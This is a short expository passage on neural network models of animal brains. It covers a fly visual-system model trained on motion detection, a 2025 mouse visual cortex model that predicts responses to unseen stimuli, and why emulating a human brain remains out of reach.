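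Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled the fly's visual system without measurements of all the properties of its neurons and connections. They built a network with the known wiring of 64 cell types and estimated the unknown properties by training it to detect motion. The network's activity agreed with experiments from 26 earlier studies, although they had not trained it on recordings of neurons.

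Work on mice bears more directly on the claim that a model cannot work in conditions outside its training. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues reported that a network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films could predict how the neurons would respond to kinds of image absent from its training, such as patterns of moving dots. The network predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex, not the behaviour of the mice.

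These models are counterexamples to the claim that a nervous system is too complex for people to make useful predictions about it, but none comes close to emulating a whole animal. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's, and nobody has mapped all of its connections. Even a complete map would show the connections at a single moment, and much of human intelligence lies in learning, which changes them.
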